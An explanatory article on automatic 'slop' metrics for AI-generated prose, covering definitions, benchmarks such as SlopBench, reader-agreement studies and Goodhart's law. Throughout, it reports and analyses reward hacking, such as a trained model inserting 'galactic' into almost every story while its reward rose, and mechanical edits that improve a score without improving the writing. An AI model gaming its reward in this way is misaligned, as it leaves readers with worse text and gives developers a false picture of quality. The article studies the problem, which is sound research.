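# Using slop metrics as feedback for language models, and the risk that models learn to game them

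## What slop is and how a score is fed back to a model

Slop is text that readers find generic, repetitive or empty, usually written by a language model. A slop metric is an automatic score intended to measure how much slop a text or set of texts contains. Researchers use such scores to compare models. *SlopBench* (2026), for instance, ranks models on 19,928 outputs to 112 prompts. Developers can also feed a score back to the model that wrote the text, using it to reward clean prose, penalize sloppy prose or filter the text the model learns from. They hope this will improve the writing, but the model may learn to score well in ways that don't help readers.

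*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime; it later meant animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture that they thought lazy and all alike. When image generators arrived, people began using it for machine-made pictures, and then for machine output of every kind. In June 2025, the Cambridge Dictionary added a new sense, "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when made by artificial intelligence.

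### Two definitions

The dictionary phrase "very low quality" doesn't give a programmer anything to count. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that any formal definition will cleanly separate slop from everything else, so they offer three typical properties instead. Slop has superficial competence, meaning that it looks skilled but lacks substance, craft or anything to communicate, like an office memo with good grammar and no point. It involves asymmetric effort, because a quick prompt replaces work that would otherwise have taken real labour. It is also easy to mass-produce. A program that has only the text cannot measure the last two properties, because they concern how the text was made. That leaves superficial competence, which researchers have tried to measure in two quite different ways.

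One approach, used in *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), is to treat slop as the patterns that a model uses far more often than people do. The researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit, counted words and short word sequences, and divided each frequency by the corresponding frequency in human text. In the output of gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human writing. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" (a cliché after the software has removed the small words) appeared 1,192 times as often. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in some models as in human prose. Related models overuse similar patterns and unrelated ones differ, so a list drawn up for one model may fit another badly.

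On this definition, slop is a property of a body of text more than of any single piece. A princess called Elara is slop only when the name recurs across many of a model's stories. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model that replies to counselling patients. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a problem. The count is also limited, because a high ratio shows that a model writes differently from people, but not necessarily worse.

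Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, start from the reader. They asked 19 people with expertise in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to say what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers under three headings:

- Information utility: whether the text has enough content for its length (density) and whether that content bears on the request (relevance).
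- Information quality: whether the facts are right, and whether the text is biased.
- Style quality: repetition and templated structure, coherence, and tone, which takes in unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly difficult vocabulary.

Relevance came up most often, in nine of the 19 answers, while factual accuracy and repetition each came up in seven. None of the criteria listed requires a machine author, and Shaib and colleagues point out that human writing can read as slop and that plenty of machine writing does not. Someone has to judge whether a text fits this definition, and the professional copy-editors Shaib and colleagues had hired agreed poorly when asked simply whether a text was slop. Li and Banks, who studied 516 Reddit posts and comments on the subject, include such disagreement in their definition by calling slop "audience-contested".

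Slop as readers judge it and slop as a phrase counter measures it overlap on repetition and little else. A reader would call an irrelevant answer slop even if it had no overused phrases for the counter to flag. The counter might also penalize a good story because its heroine is named Elara, a name language models overuse. Anyone who trains a model to lower the count in order to please readers is relying on the overlap.

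### Why developers want a score at all

Training by reward works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for mathematics problems with known results or code with tests to pass. Baldo and colleagues note that such verifiable rewards hold up under much longer training than scores learned from people's preferences do. A program can't check whether a short story is good in the same way, and human readers are slow and expensive compared with a training run that goes through hundreds of texts at every step.

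A model's writing can therefore get worse while its other abilities improve. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about users who found GPT-5.2's prose unwieldy and hard to read compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. The company had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Altman did not blame the lack of a score, but a team with a trustworthy measure of prose quality could have seen the decline and trained the model against it.

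### Where a score can act

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Once upon a time, Princess", a model might put most of the probability on "Elara" and a little on "Nadia". The policy is the model viewed as a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a base model, and post-training on examples and rewards turns it into an assistant. A slop score can influence this process at five points.

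The simplest way to use a slop score is to leave the model unchanged and choose among its drafts. In best-of-n, the software generates n texts for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the best score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a selection step like this, although "SLOP" in its title is an acronym unrelated to bad prose. Best-of-16 requires sixteen drafts for every answer and can't remove a flaw they all share, so if every draft names the princess Elara, the answer will too.

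A developer can also block particular words while the model is writing. Banning a token outright is crude because tokens are fragments. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built acts only after a whole listed phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The score is simply whether a phrase is on the list. Developers can adjust the strength of the penalty, so that "tapestry" is rare in general but can still appear in an essay about tapestries.

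Blocking has to be repeated for every text. To change the habit itself, a developer can build preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two continuations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then raises the probability of the chosen continuation relative to the rejected one. People can mark the continuations, or the developer can generate two drafts and use a slop metric to mark the one with less slop as chosen. Paech and colleagues work with single tokens. For the prompt about the princess, their example lists "Elara" as rejected and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as acceptable alternatives. A developer can also use pairs marked by people to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a text is. Its predictions can then serve as scores elsewhere.

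In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, each text receives a score called its reward, and the update makes texts with high rewards more likely. Any automatic measure can serve as the reward, even a flawed one. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a reward built on SARI, a standard metric that compares a simplified sentence with a human reference. Outputs that ran too long often scored higher than the same outputs cut short, so the researchers added a penalty that shrinks the reward exponentially once a text exceeds the reference by more than five words. They had already added a penalty for copying the source sentence. SARI is not a slop metric, but anyone who turns a text score into a reward will probably have to add similar corrections.

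A developer can also use the score before training, by scoring the texts in the training set and removing the worst so that the model imitates cleaner prose. Because the filtering happens before training, the model can't adapt to it draft by draft, as it can to a reward. But the filter can leave some slop in the training set and remove good writing by mistake.

### The reward update on four drafts

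Reinforcement learning puts the most sustained pressure on a score, so its arithmetic is worth seeing. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the policy write a group of G texts for the same prompt and compares each text with the rest of its group. The advantage of text i is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose we prompt a model to write the opening line of a story about a lighthouse keeper, and an invented metric gives each draft a slop score from 0 (clean) to 10, mainly for stock names and phrases. The reward is 10 minus the slop score. The mean of the four rewards below is 5.

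| Draft | Slop score | Reward | Advantage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elara's heart hammered against her ribs as the lamp shimmered." | 9 | 1 | −4 | much less likely |
| "The sea was not just water; it was memory." | 6 | 4 | −1 | slightly less likely |
| "Tom let the lamp go out twice that winter, and whispered it to nobody." | 4 | 6 | +1 | slightly likelier |
| "The lamp was on. The sea was there. It was night." | 1 | 9 | +4 | much likelier |

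The update makes the Elara line much less likely, as intended. But it gives the largest increase to the lamp-and-sea line, the dullest of the four, which has no stock phrases because it has hardly any content. Most readers would probably prefer the line about Tom, which scored three points worse than the lamp-and-sea line because it contains "whispered". The advantage applies to the whole text, so every token in the lamp-and-sea line becomes more likely. This reinforces the line's flat rhythm along with its lack of clichés, since a single score for the draft cannot separate the two.

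Only differences between drafts in the same group affect the update. If all four drafts had named their main character Elara, the name would have lowered every reward and the mean by the same amount, and no advantage would have changed. The update therefore doesn't penalize a habit that has spread to every draft until the policy, by chance, writes something else. The original version of the method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Baldo and colleagues omit this step. In the example, the division would turn −4, −1, +1 and +4 into roughly −1.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +1.4, which favors the same drafts. Its main effect is that a group of drafts with nearly equal rewards changes the policy as much as a group with very unequal ones.

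One such update changes little, but small preferences in the score add up over a long run. The creative-writing run of Baldo and colleagues drew 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step for 200 steps, or about 100,000 scored stories. Developers often limit this drift by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, they sample texts from the trained model, calculate how many times more probable each is under the trained model than under the starting one, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Zero means no change. At 1 nat, the trained model's texts are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. The penalty discourages large departures from the starting model, but it is the same for a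 good departure as for a bad one.

### Goodhart's law

The dull line in the table won because the score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wanted. This general problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper, later reprinted as the chapter *Problems of Monetary Management*, he reviewed the troubled results of a new approach to managing money that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. He observed, about measures of the money supply, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave the law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

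In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska retell the classic illustration of gaming a target, a possibly apocryphal Soviet cartoon from the 1950s. A nail factory with a production target in tons meets it by making one gigantic nail. They observe that nobody lied, because the nail exists, and that no rule forbade it. The equivalent in training is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that leave the text no better or make it worse. The factory's managers presumably gamed their target on purpose, but a language model can do so without intending to, because training strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why.

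Feeding a slop score back to a model may well improve the score without improving the prose. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model using only a reward model's scores for its stories, the reward kept rising while results on a separate writing benchmark fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model had learned from human preferences between stories, but the stories it rewarded were slop by the counting definition.

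Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, ran into the problem without any training. They measure slop in machine-written scientific papers by signs of incoherent reasoning, such as the share of sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to. When they prompted a language model to revise papers directly against these measures, the scores fell but the reasoning remained incoherent. This could happen because adding "see Section 3" lowers the share even if the argument doesn't need Section 3. They did better with a procedure that used the measures to locate faults and then kept an edit only if the paper's experiment records supported it. This procedure closed 63% of the gap to human papers that remained after the best ordinary revision method.

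## What slop metrics count and whether readers agree with them

Most slop metrics count surface features, such as stock phrases and paragraph length, which a program can measure without understanding the text. A model can game only the features a metric counts. Readers may care about quite different things, and they don't always agree with each other.

### What a program can count

One family of metrics compares a model's choice of words with people's. The ratio that Paech and colleagues calculate is an example, with f for the frequency of a word or short sequence p:

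$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Antislop compares how often a model uses words and word sequences with how often people use them. The human frequencies for single words come from wordfreq, a published set of word counts. Those for sequences come from Reddit stories and books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The patterns with the highest ratios of model to human frequency make up the model's "slop fingerprint". Samuel Paech, the paper's first author, also created EQ-Bench, a group of public benchmarks for language models. The EQ-Bench slop score is also based on words and phrases that models use more than people do.

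A high ratio doesn't mean that readers see the pattern often. Suppose that people write a certain name once in 100 million words and a model writes it once in 1,000. The ratio is 100,000. If people write a certain phrase once in 1,000 words and the model writes it once in 200, the ratio is only 5, but the model's readers will see the phrase five times as often as the name. The ratio is also undefined for anything that never occurs in the human corpus, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. *SlopBench* had this problem with the em dash, which is absent from two of its four human corpora.

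Fixed lists of tells are cruder. Someone lists the words and constructions that seem typical of machines, and a program searches every model's output for them. People use such lists too. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) catalogs the reasons people gave for identifying writing as machine-made. One reason was "WP:AIVOCAB", the shortcut to Wikipedia's list of AI vocabulary, and others were single words such as "highlighting" and "whilst". But people also complained of "a lot of words about not much", which no word list can detect, and some gave reasons like "LLM-like language", which the study classifies as "Circular".

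A program can also look for repetition across a model's own outputs, which requires no human corpus. It might check how many answers to the same request begin alike, or how often two stories share a character's name. To measure repetition within a single text, Shaib and colleagues use file compression, since a repetitive text compresses more than a varied one. They also count templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. This can catch a repeated sentence pattern even when the words change.

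The remaining metrics measure length and rhythm. Programs compare a text's word count with the length requested, or measure how much its sentences and paragraphs vary in length. Paragraphs of nearly equal length can make a text feel mechanical, but many documents written by people have them too.

### Four axes and a weighted sum

*SlopBench* (September 2026) combines all four kinds of measurement. Its creators work at Slashy, which makes an AI email client. They gave 18 models from eleven developers the same 112 tasks, all written by hand: 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, which produced 19,928 outputs. The scorer rates each model from 0 to 100 on four axes, and higher scores mean more slop.

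Length inflation, C, measures how far the outputs overrun the task's word limit. If an output x has n(x) words and the limit for its task is u, then

$$C = 100\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max\left(0,\ \frac{n(x)}{u}-1\right)\right)$$

where X is the set of the model's outputs. Staying within the limit scores 0, and an average overrun of 100% scores 100. The scorer caps the average but not the individual overruns, so a few runaway answers can dominate. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the worst length score of the 18 models, 19.2, even though its median output is 28% under the limit. Three of its replies ran to more than 2,100 words when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70. If the scorer capped each overrun separately, the model would score 8.3.

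Opener repetition, T, concerns the first five words. For each task, the scorer finds the most common five-word opening and the share of the model's attempts that use it. The average of these shares is p̄, and N is the average number of attempts:

$$T = 100\,\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar p-1/N}{1-1/N}\right)\right)$$

With ten attempts, even a model that never repeats itself has a share of 1/10, so the formula subtracts that minimum. Mistral Large scores 91.2, meaning that on average about nine of its ten answers to a task opened with the same five words. The match must be exact, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

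Rhythm flattening, R, compares variation in paragraph length with human writing. The scorer takes the standard deviation of paragraph word counts in each output and averages it to get v for the model. With v_h as the corresponding human average,

$$R = 100\,\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{v}{v_h}\right)\right)$$

The axis L covers lexical tells. The scorer looks for 17 classes of expression, including "delve", "circle back", "reach out", sentences of the "not X but Y" type, groups of three and apologies, and it leaves out one broad count of dashes so that em dashes don't count twice. Each tell scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do and rises in a straight line to 100 at three times the human rate. If people never use it and the model does, it gets a flat 50. L is the average over the tells that either side uses. The final score is a weighted sum:

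$$0.35C + 0.30T + 0.20R + 0.15L$$

The developers chose these weights themselves and did not derive them from readers' judgments.

The human writing used for comparison comes from old emails from the energy company Enron, blog posts, tweets and messages from the chat service Discord, all written before ChatGPT. The writers weren't answering the benchmark's prompts, and their habits differ from what a user might want today. In email, for example, the median model scores 100 for greetings because it greets people at least three times as often as Enron's staff did. The corpora also limit the rhythm axis. The blog and tweet collections have no usable paragraph breaks, and the Discord messages vary so little that all 18 models vary more and score zero. The four axes all distinguish between models only in email.

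### A better score for the same prose

The total has little to do with the quality of a sentence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model writes emails with a limit of 110 words, and every email has two paragraphs, of 52 and 80 words. The total of 132 words is 20% over the limit, so C is 20. On average, the most common opening accounts for 46% of the attempts at a task. With ten attempts, (0.46 − 0.10)/0.90 is 0.40, so T is 40. The standard deviation of the paragraph lengths is 14, which is 30% below an assumed human average of 20, so R is 30. Half the tells score 100 and half score 0, so L is 50. The total score is 7 + 12 + 6 + 7.5, or 32.5, about the same as Qwen 3.7 Max scored for its emails on the real benchmark.

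Now suppose that the model makes three mechanical changes:

| Axis | Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.35 | 20 | Cut the email to 108 words | 0 |
| Openers | 0.30 | 40 | Start each attempt with a different five words | 0 |
| Rhythm | 0.20 | 30 | Make the paragraphs 34 and 74 words long | 0 |
| Tells | 0.15 | 50 | None | 50 |
| Total | | 32.5 | | 7.5 |

The shorter paragraphs have a standard deviation of 20, which matches the human average. If the cuts leave the rate of stock phrases unchanged, only the 7.5 points for tells remain. The best real email score was DeepSeek V4 Pro's 20.3, so the invented model would take the lead. A user who asked for 110 words would welcome the shorter email unless the cuts removed the date of the meeting, and the scorer wouldn't detect that omission.

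The three axes that such changes can shift make up 85% of the score's weight, and stock phrases, which readers are more likely to notice in a single email, make up the other 15%. This weighting would matter more if a developer used the total as a reward than it does for the team's intended purpose, which was to compare models that nobody had trained on the score.

### An unstable ranking

The benchmark's ranking of models is also mostly uncertain. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest slop score, at 21.1, and Mistral Large had the highest, at 40.6. To test how much the ranking depended on the score's weights, the team drew 500 random sets of weights and ranked the models again with each set. Mistral Large stayed last in 97% of the draws and Kimi stayed first in 58%, but no draw reproduced the full order. The team also resampled the tasks 500 times. Only Mistral Large kept a single position across the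 95% interval, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from the cleanest model to the eighth sloppiest.

A single score hides the differences between models' faults, and its weights determine how much each fault counts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, repeats its openings less than any other model but has the worst length score. It came first for email and workplace chat but did badly on social posts. *SlopBench* therefore recommends reading the four axes separately.

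A public website tested whether ordinary readers agreed with the formula's ranking of models. Visitors saw two outputs for the same task, without the models' names, and picked the sloppier one or marked both. The site turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each win raises a player's rating and each loss lowers it. If readers agreed with the formula, models with high slop scores would have low ratings. The correlation between slop scores and ratings was −0.115, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.37, which is compatible with moderate agreement, no relation or moderate disagreement.

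The votes were too noisy to show even that readers disagree with the formula. The team simulated votes on 18 equally sloppy models, and 90% of the ratings fell between 1424 and 1577 by chance. Fifteen of the 18 real ratings fell in that range. More votes of the same kind would not help much, because each vote moves a rating by a step that doesn't shrink as votes accumulate. About 4,500 balanced comparisons, analyzed with a different statistical method, would give much more precise ratings.

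The team had also planned to use lexical diversity, on the common assumption that machine prose has a poor vocabulary. They measured it with MTLD, roughly the average number of words a text runs before repeated words push its variety below a set level. All 18 models scored higher than the human writers in all four domains. The short tweets and chat messages may distort the comparison, but the model and human emails are similar in length, and there the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, against 101.5 for the human emails from Enron. Rewarding diversity to reduce slop would therefore push models further from human writing. A wide vocabulary also doesn't prevent repetition, since Mistral Large, which kept reusing its openings, had an average diversity score.

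Many of the well-known tells no longer distinguish models from people. The median model used "delve", "tapestry" and related nouns, "as an AI" and "do not hesitate" no more often than people did. Across the 64 combinations of tell and domain, the median score was 0 in 33 and 100 in 15, and only one fell between them. The axis mostly shows which expressions a model overuses and gives little information about how much. Anything above three times the human rate scores 100, so a developer who trained on the axis would see no gain from modestly reducing a phrase that the model used ten times as often as people.

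Models still use the em dash far more often than people in every comparison. Model averages ranged from 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, while the highest human rate was 0.041. The gap may partly reflect typing habits in old emails and chat messages. Published books would give a very different baseline. A model trained to match the benchmark's corpora would have to give up em dashes, which many good writers use.

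### Do readers agree on what is slop?

A noisy website vote might be a poor way to ask readers about slop. Shaib and colleagues instead asked professional copy-editors with 15 to 30 years of experience. Five editors took part in a pilot, and three of them went on to judge news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles were written by humans, some by machines, and some by machines instructed to avoid obvious signs of AI. For each text, the editors said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labeled the faults. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

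The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two editors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two editors who each call a third of texts slop at random would agree on about 56% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the news articles, the three pairs of editors scored −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. On all the texts together, they scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. If each editor called a third of texts slop, a kappa of 0.29 would mean agreeing on about 68% of texts, and −0.15 would mean agreeing on about 49%.

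Kappa can understate agreement when one label is much less common than the other, so the researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to that imbalance. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for news, which is still only poor to moderate agreement. The editors agreed more about where the faults were. Between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted in the articles overlapped with another's highlighting, though some of the overlap is probably because one editor marked more than three times as many passages per article as another. Still, people seem to agree more readily that a paragraph has a problem than that a whole text is slop.

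No single score can match all three editors, because they disagreed with each other. Over all the texts, the strongest predictors of an editor calling a text slop were irrelevance, low density of information and poor tone. In the short answers, factual errors and bad structure mattered most. A program that counts openings and stock phrases can detect little of this kind of fault. The researchers tried a wide range of automatic features, including word frequencies, readability formulas and measures of sentence structure. The best set used only syntax and reached an AUROC of 0.68, meaning that when given one slop text and one clean text, it scored the slop text higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

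Language models did no better in this test, although they received the same written guide as the editors. The editors called about 35% of the texts slop. GPT-5 flagged 8%, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%, and each found only 8% to 12% of the texts that the editors marked as slop. The editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's flags, barely more than if it had picked texts at random. The passages it highlighted matched theirs no better, and five worked examples hardly helped. A small model that the researchers fine-tuned on the task did better, with about 30% precision and recall, so the failure is partly due to a lack of training. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Models used as judges also have biases, which become more serious once a model trains on their grades.

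When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one type of fault at a time, the passages it marked still overlapped little with those the editors marked. GPT-5 marked 374 passages, and the editors marked 135. Its results for whole articles looked much better than before. It marked at least one passage in 80% of articles, close to the editors' 82%, and its precision for whether an article had any fault was 0.81. However, flagging articles at random would give about the same precision, because 82% of them have a fault.

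### Better prose with fewer clichés

One study is more encouraging, because a model's clichés and its readers' complaints declined together. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared machine imitations of 50 well-known authors with imitations by people. The human writers were 28 students and graduates of leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard advanced degree in creative writing. They wrote three excerpts of up to 450 words for each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

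The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to produce the passage from the description. They left the passages that the human writers were imitating out of the training data. The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers collected 10,920 judgments, half about overall quality and half about closeness to the author's style.

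The results appear below as odds ratios. Values above 1 favor the machine and values below 1 favor the human writer.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the machine text by the odds of choosing the human text. MFA-trained readers chose the prompted models' text about a quarter of the time (a ratio of 0.13), and fine-tuning raised that to 58% (1.87). General readers chose the fine-tuned model's text 70% of the time (5.42).

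Fine-tuning also reduced the signs of machine writing. Pangram, a detector that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. To count clichés, the researchers asked Claude 4.1 Opus to list them in each excerpt. Because the model tended to list too many, two of the researchers checked its lists separately and kept only the items that both accepted. Cliché density fell after fine-tuning. Because people judged each phrase in context, this count was more careful than one based on a fixed list, but the method would be far too slow to score every draft in a training run.

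Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested how much of the link between detector scores and readers' choices clichés explained. Among prompted excerpts, MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose those with high detector scores. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a statistical association passes through a third variable, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, its share was 1.3%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that readers' preferences changed because fine-tuning removed quirks such as clichés.

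The analysis does not support so strong a claim. The study did not test prompted excerpts with only their clichés removed. Fine-tuning changed the vocabulary, sentences and narrator's voice together, and the study then used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward wording. Even before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for less than one-fifth of the effect. The analysis also applies only to MFA-trained readers. General readers already preferred the quality of the prompted models' writing with its clichés, so removing clichés cannot explain their initial preference.

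Still, when a model in the study was trained on good books, its cliché density fell and trained readers liked its writing better, even though no one had rewarded it for using fewer clichés. A developer could reasonably track cliché density during training as one sign of improvement, though it might not stay reliable if used as a reward.

The study also suggests that it is better to ask readers to compare two passages than to ask whether one is slop. When MFA-trained readers chose the better written of two excerpts, one by a person and one by a prompted model, their kappa was 0.41, well above what the copy-editors reached with the word "slop". Some of that difference must come from the task, since choosing the better of two passages is easier than deciding whether a passage counts as slop. General readers reached a kappa of only 0.08 on the same comparisons, so a metric that matches trained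 writers' judgments may be a poor guide to what the wider public likes.

### New habits that old lists miss

Lists of tells also age. While "delve" was fading, users began to complain of a different fault, prose so compressed that they had to read it twice. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, published in October, looked for constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading:

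- Relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate".
- Nouns pressed into service as verbs, as in "calendar it".
- Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail".
- Three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator".
- Long distances between words that belong together grammatically.
- Pairs of words that never occur together in a large human corpus.

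None of these is among the 17 classes in *SlopBench*. A longer list could include some of them, but no list of phrases would catch unusual word pairs. Phrases are listed because models keep repeating them, and a model can produce a new odd pair in every sentence without ever reusing one. This may also be one reason the models in the benchmark had such diverse vocabularies.

Clark and colleagues collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from up to 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. In the essays, all nine paired inanimate subjects with lively verbs more often, and used more rare word sequences, than highly rated essays by American school students on the same assignments. The researchers also machine-translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. Most of the difficult constructions became less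 common, so the models had used them where plainer wording was available. The same procedure changed the writing of two small Llama models very little, so the effect can't be due entirely to translation software's tendency to make any text plainer.

The study counted features that other experiments had linked to difficulty, so it is another surface measure. It did not test whether people understood the texts less well. The habits it counted may also disappear as quickly as the earlier ones did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. A list compiled from the older model would already describe the newer one less well.

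The researchers suspect that the habits come from training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers but not clear ones and penalizes length. In the Olmo family of open models, the effects were stronger in the assistant than in the base model, and strongest in the version trained for reasoning. To test the idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn lists of facts into English sentences. Its reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence, minus a small penalty for every token. In many of the sentences, "that" was optional, as in "knew (that) the answer was wrong".

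Human writers include the optional "that" more often when the words after it are hard to predict. The model trained with a length penalty dropped the word more than 98% of the time at every penalty strength when there was no KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. With a KL penalty, it changed in the same direction but more slowly. The habit spread to related constructions that weren't in the training data, such as "was sure (that) the door was locked", but mostly not to unrelated ones. Every sentence was still correct, so the reward did not reflect the loss. The length axis in *SlopBench* is milder because it applies no penalty once a text fits the limit. But it has the largest weight of the four axes, and a model can meet the limit by leaving out words that help the reader.

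## Why pursuing an imperfect score can lower quality

With enough training against a flawed score, a model's writing can become worse than it was at the start, even as the score keeps improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy for quality past the point where quality itself starts to fall. They have mostly measured it with reward models and older text metrics, but the mechanisms don't depend on what the score measures.

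### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that break the link between a goal and the metric that stands in for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a metric equals true quality plus a random error, choosing the text with the best score selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. Suppose a program counts listed words in 16 stories and keeps the story with the fewest. If "tapestry" is on the list, a story about weavers will probably score worse than one about a tax office, even if it is just as well written.

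Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect. In the simplest case, quality G and error Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the metric's score M is their sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, a text that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected gain is half a point. A higher score still predicts better writing, so this kind of noise leads a developer to overestimate the improvement but doesn't make the prose worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares selecting by a noisy score to choosing basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this is the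 easiest variant to counter, because anyone who knows how noisy a metric is can discount its scores.

Noise can do more harm when very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring texts. A slop metric could have errors like that if it sometimes failed badly, for example by giving an extremely good score to any text without full stops.

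In extremal failure, the metric works on ordinary texts but stops working on unusual ones. Most readers probably prefer paragraphs of varied length to uniform ones, but a metric that rewarded variation without limit would give its best score to a text that alternated single words with page-long blocks. The developer might not notice the problem if the sample contained no such text. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this problem. The developer may have fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range of texts, or the relationship between the metric and quality may itself change beyond some point.

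Causal failure happens when a metric is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to avoid clichés and to have something to say, so a low cliché count may predict a good essay. If a program deletes the clichés from a careless essay, the count falls but the essay is still careless. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve what the students have learned.

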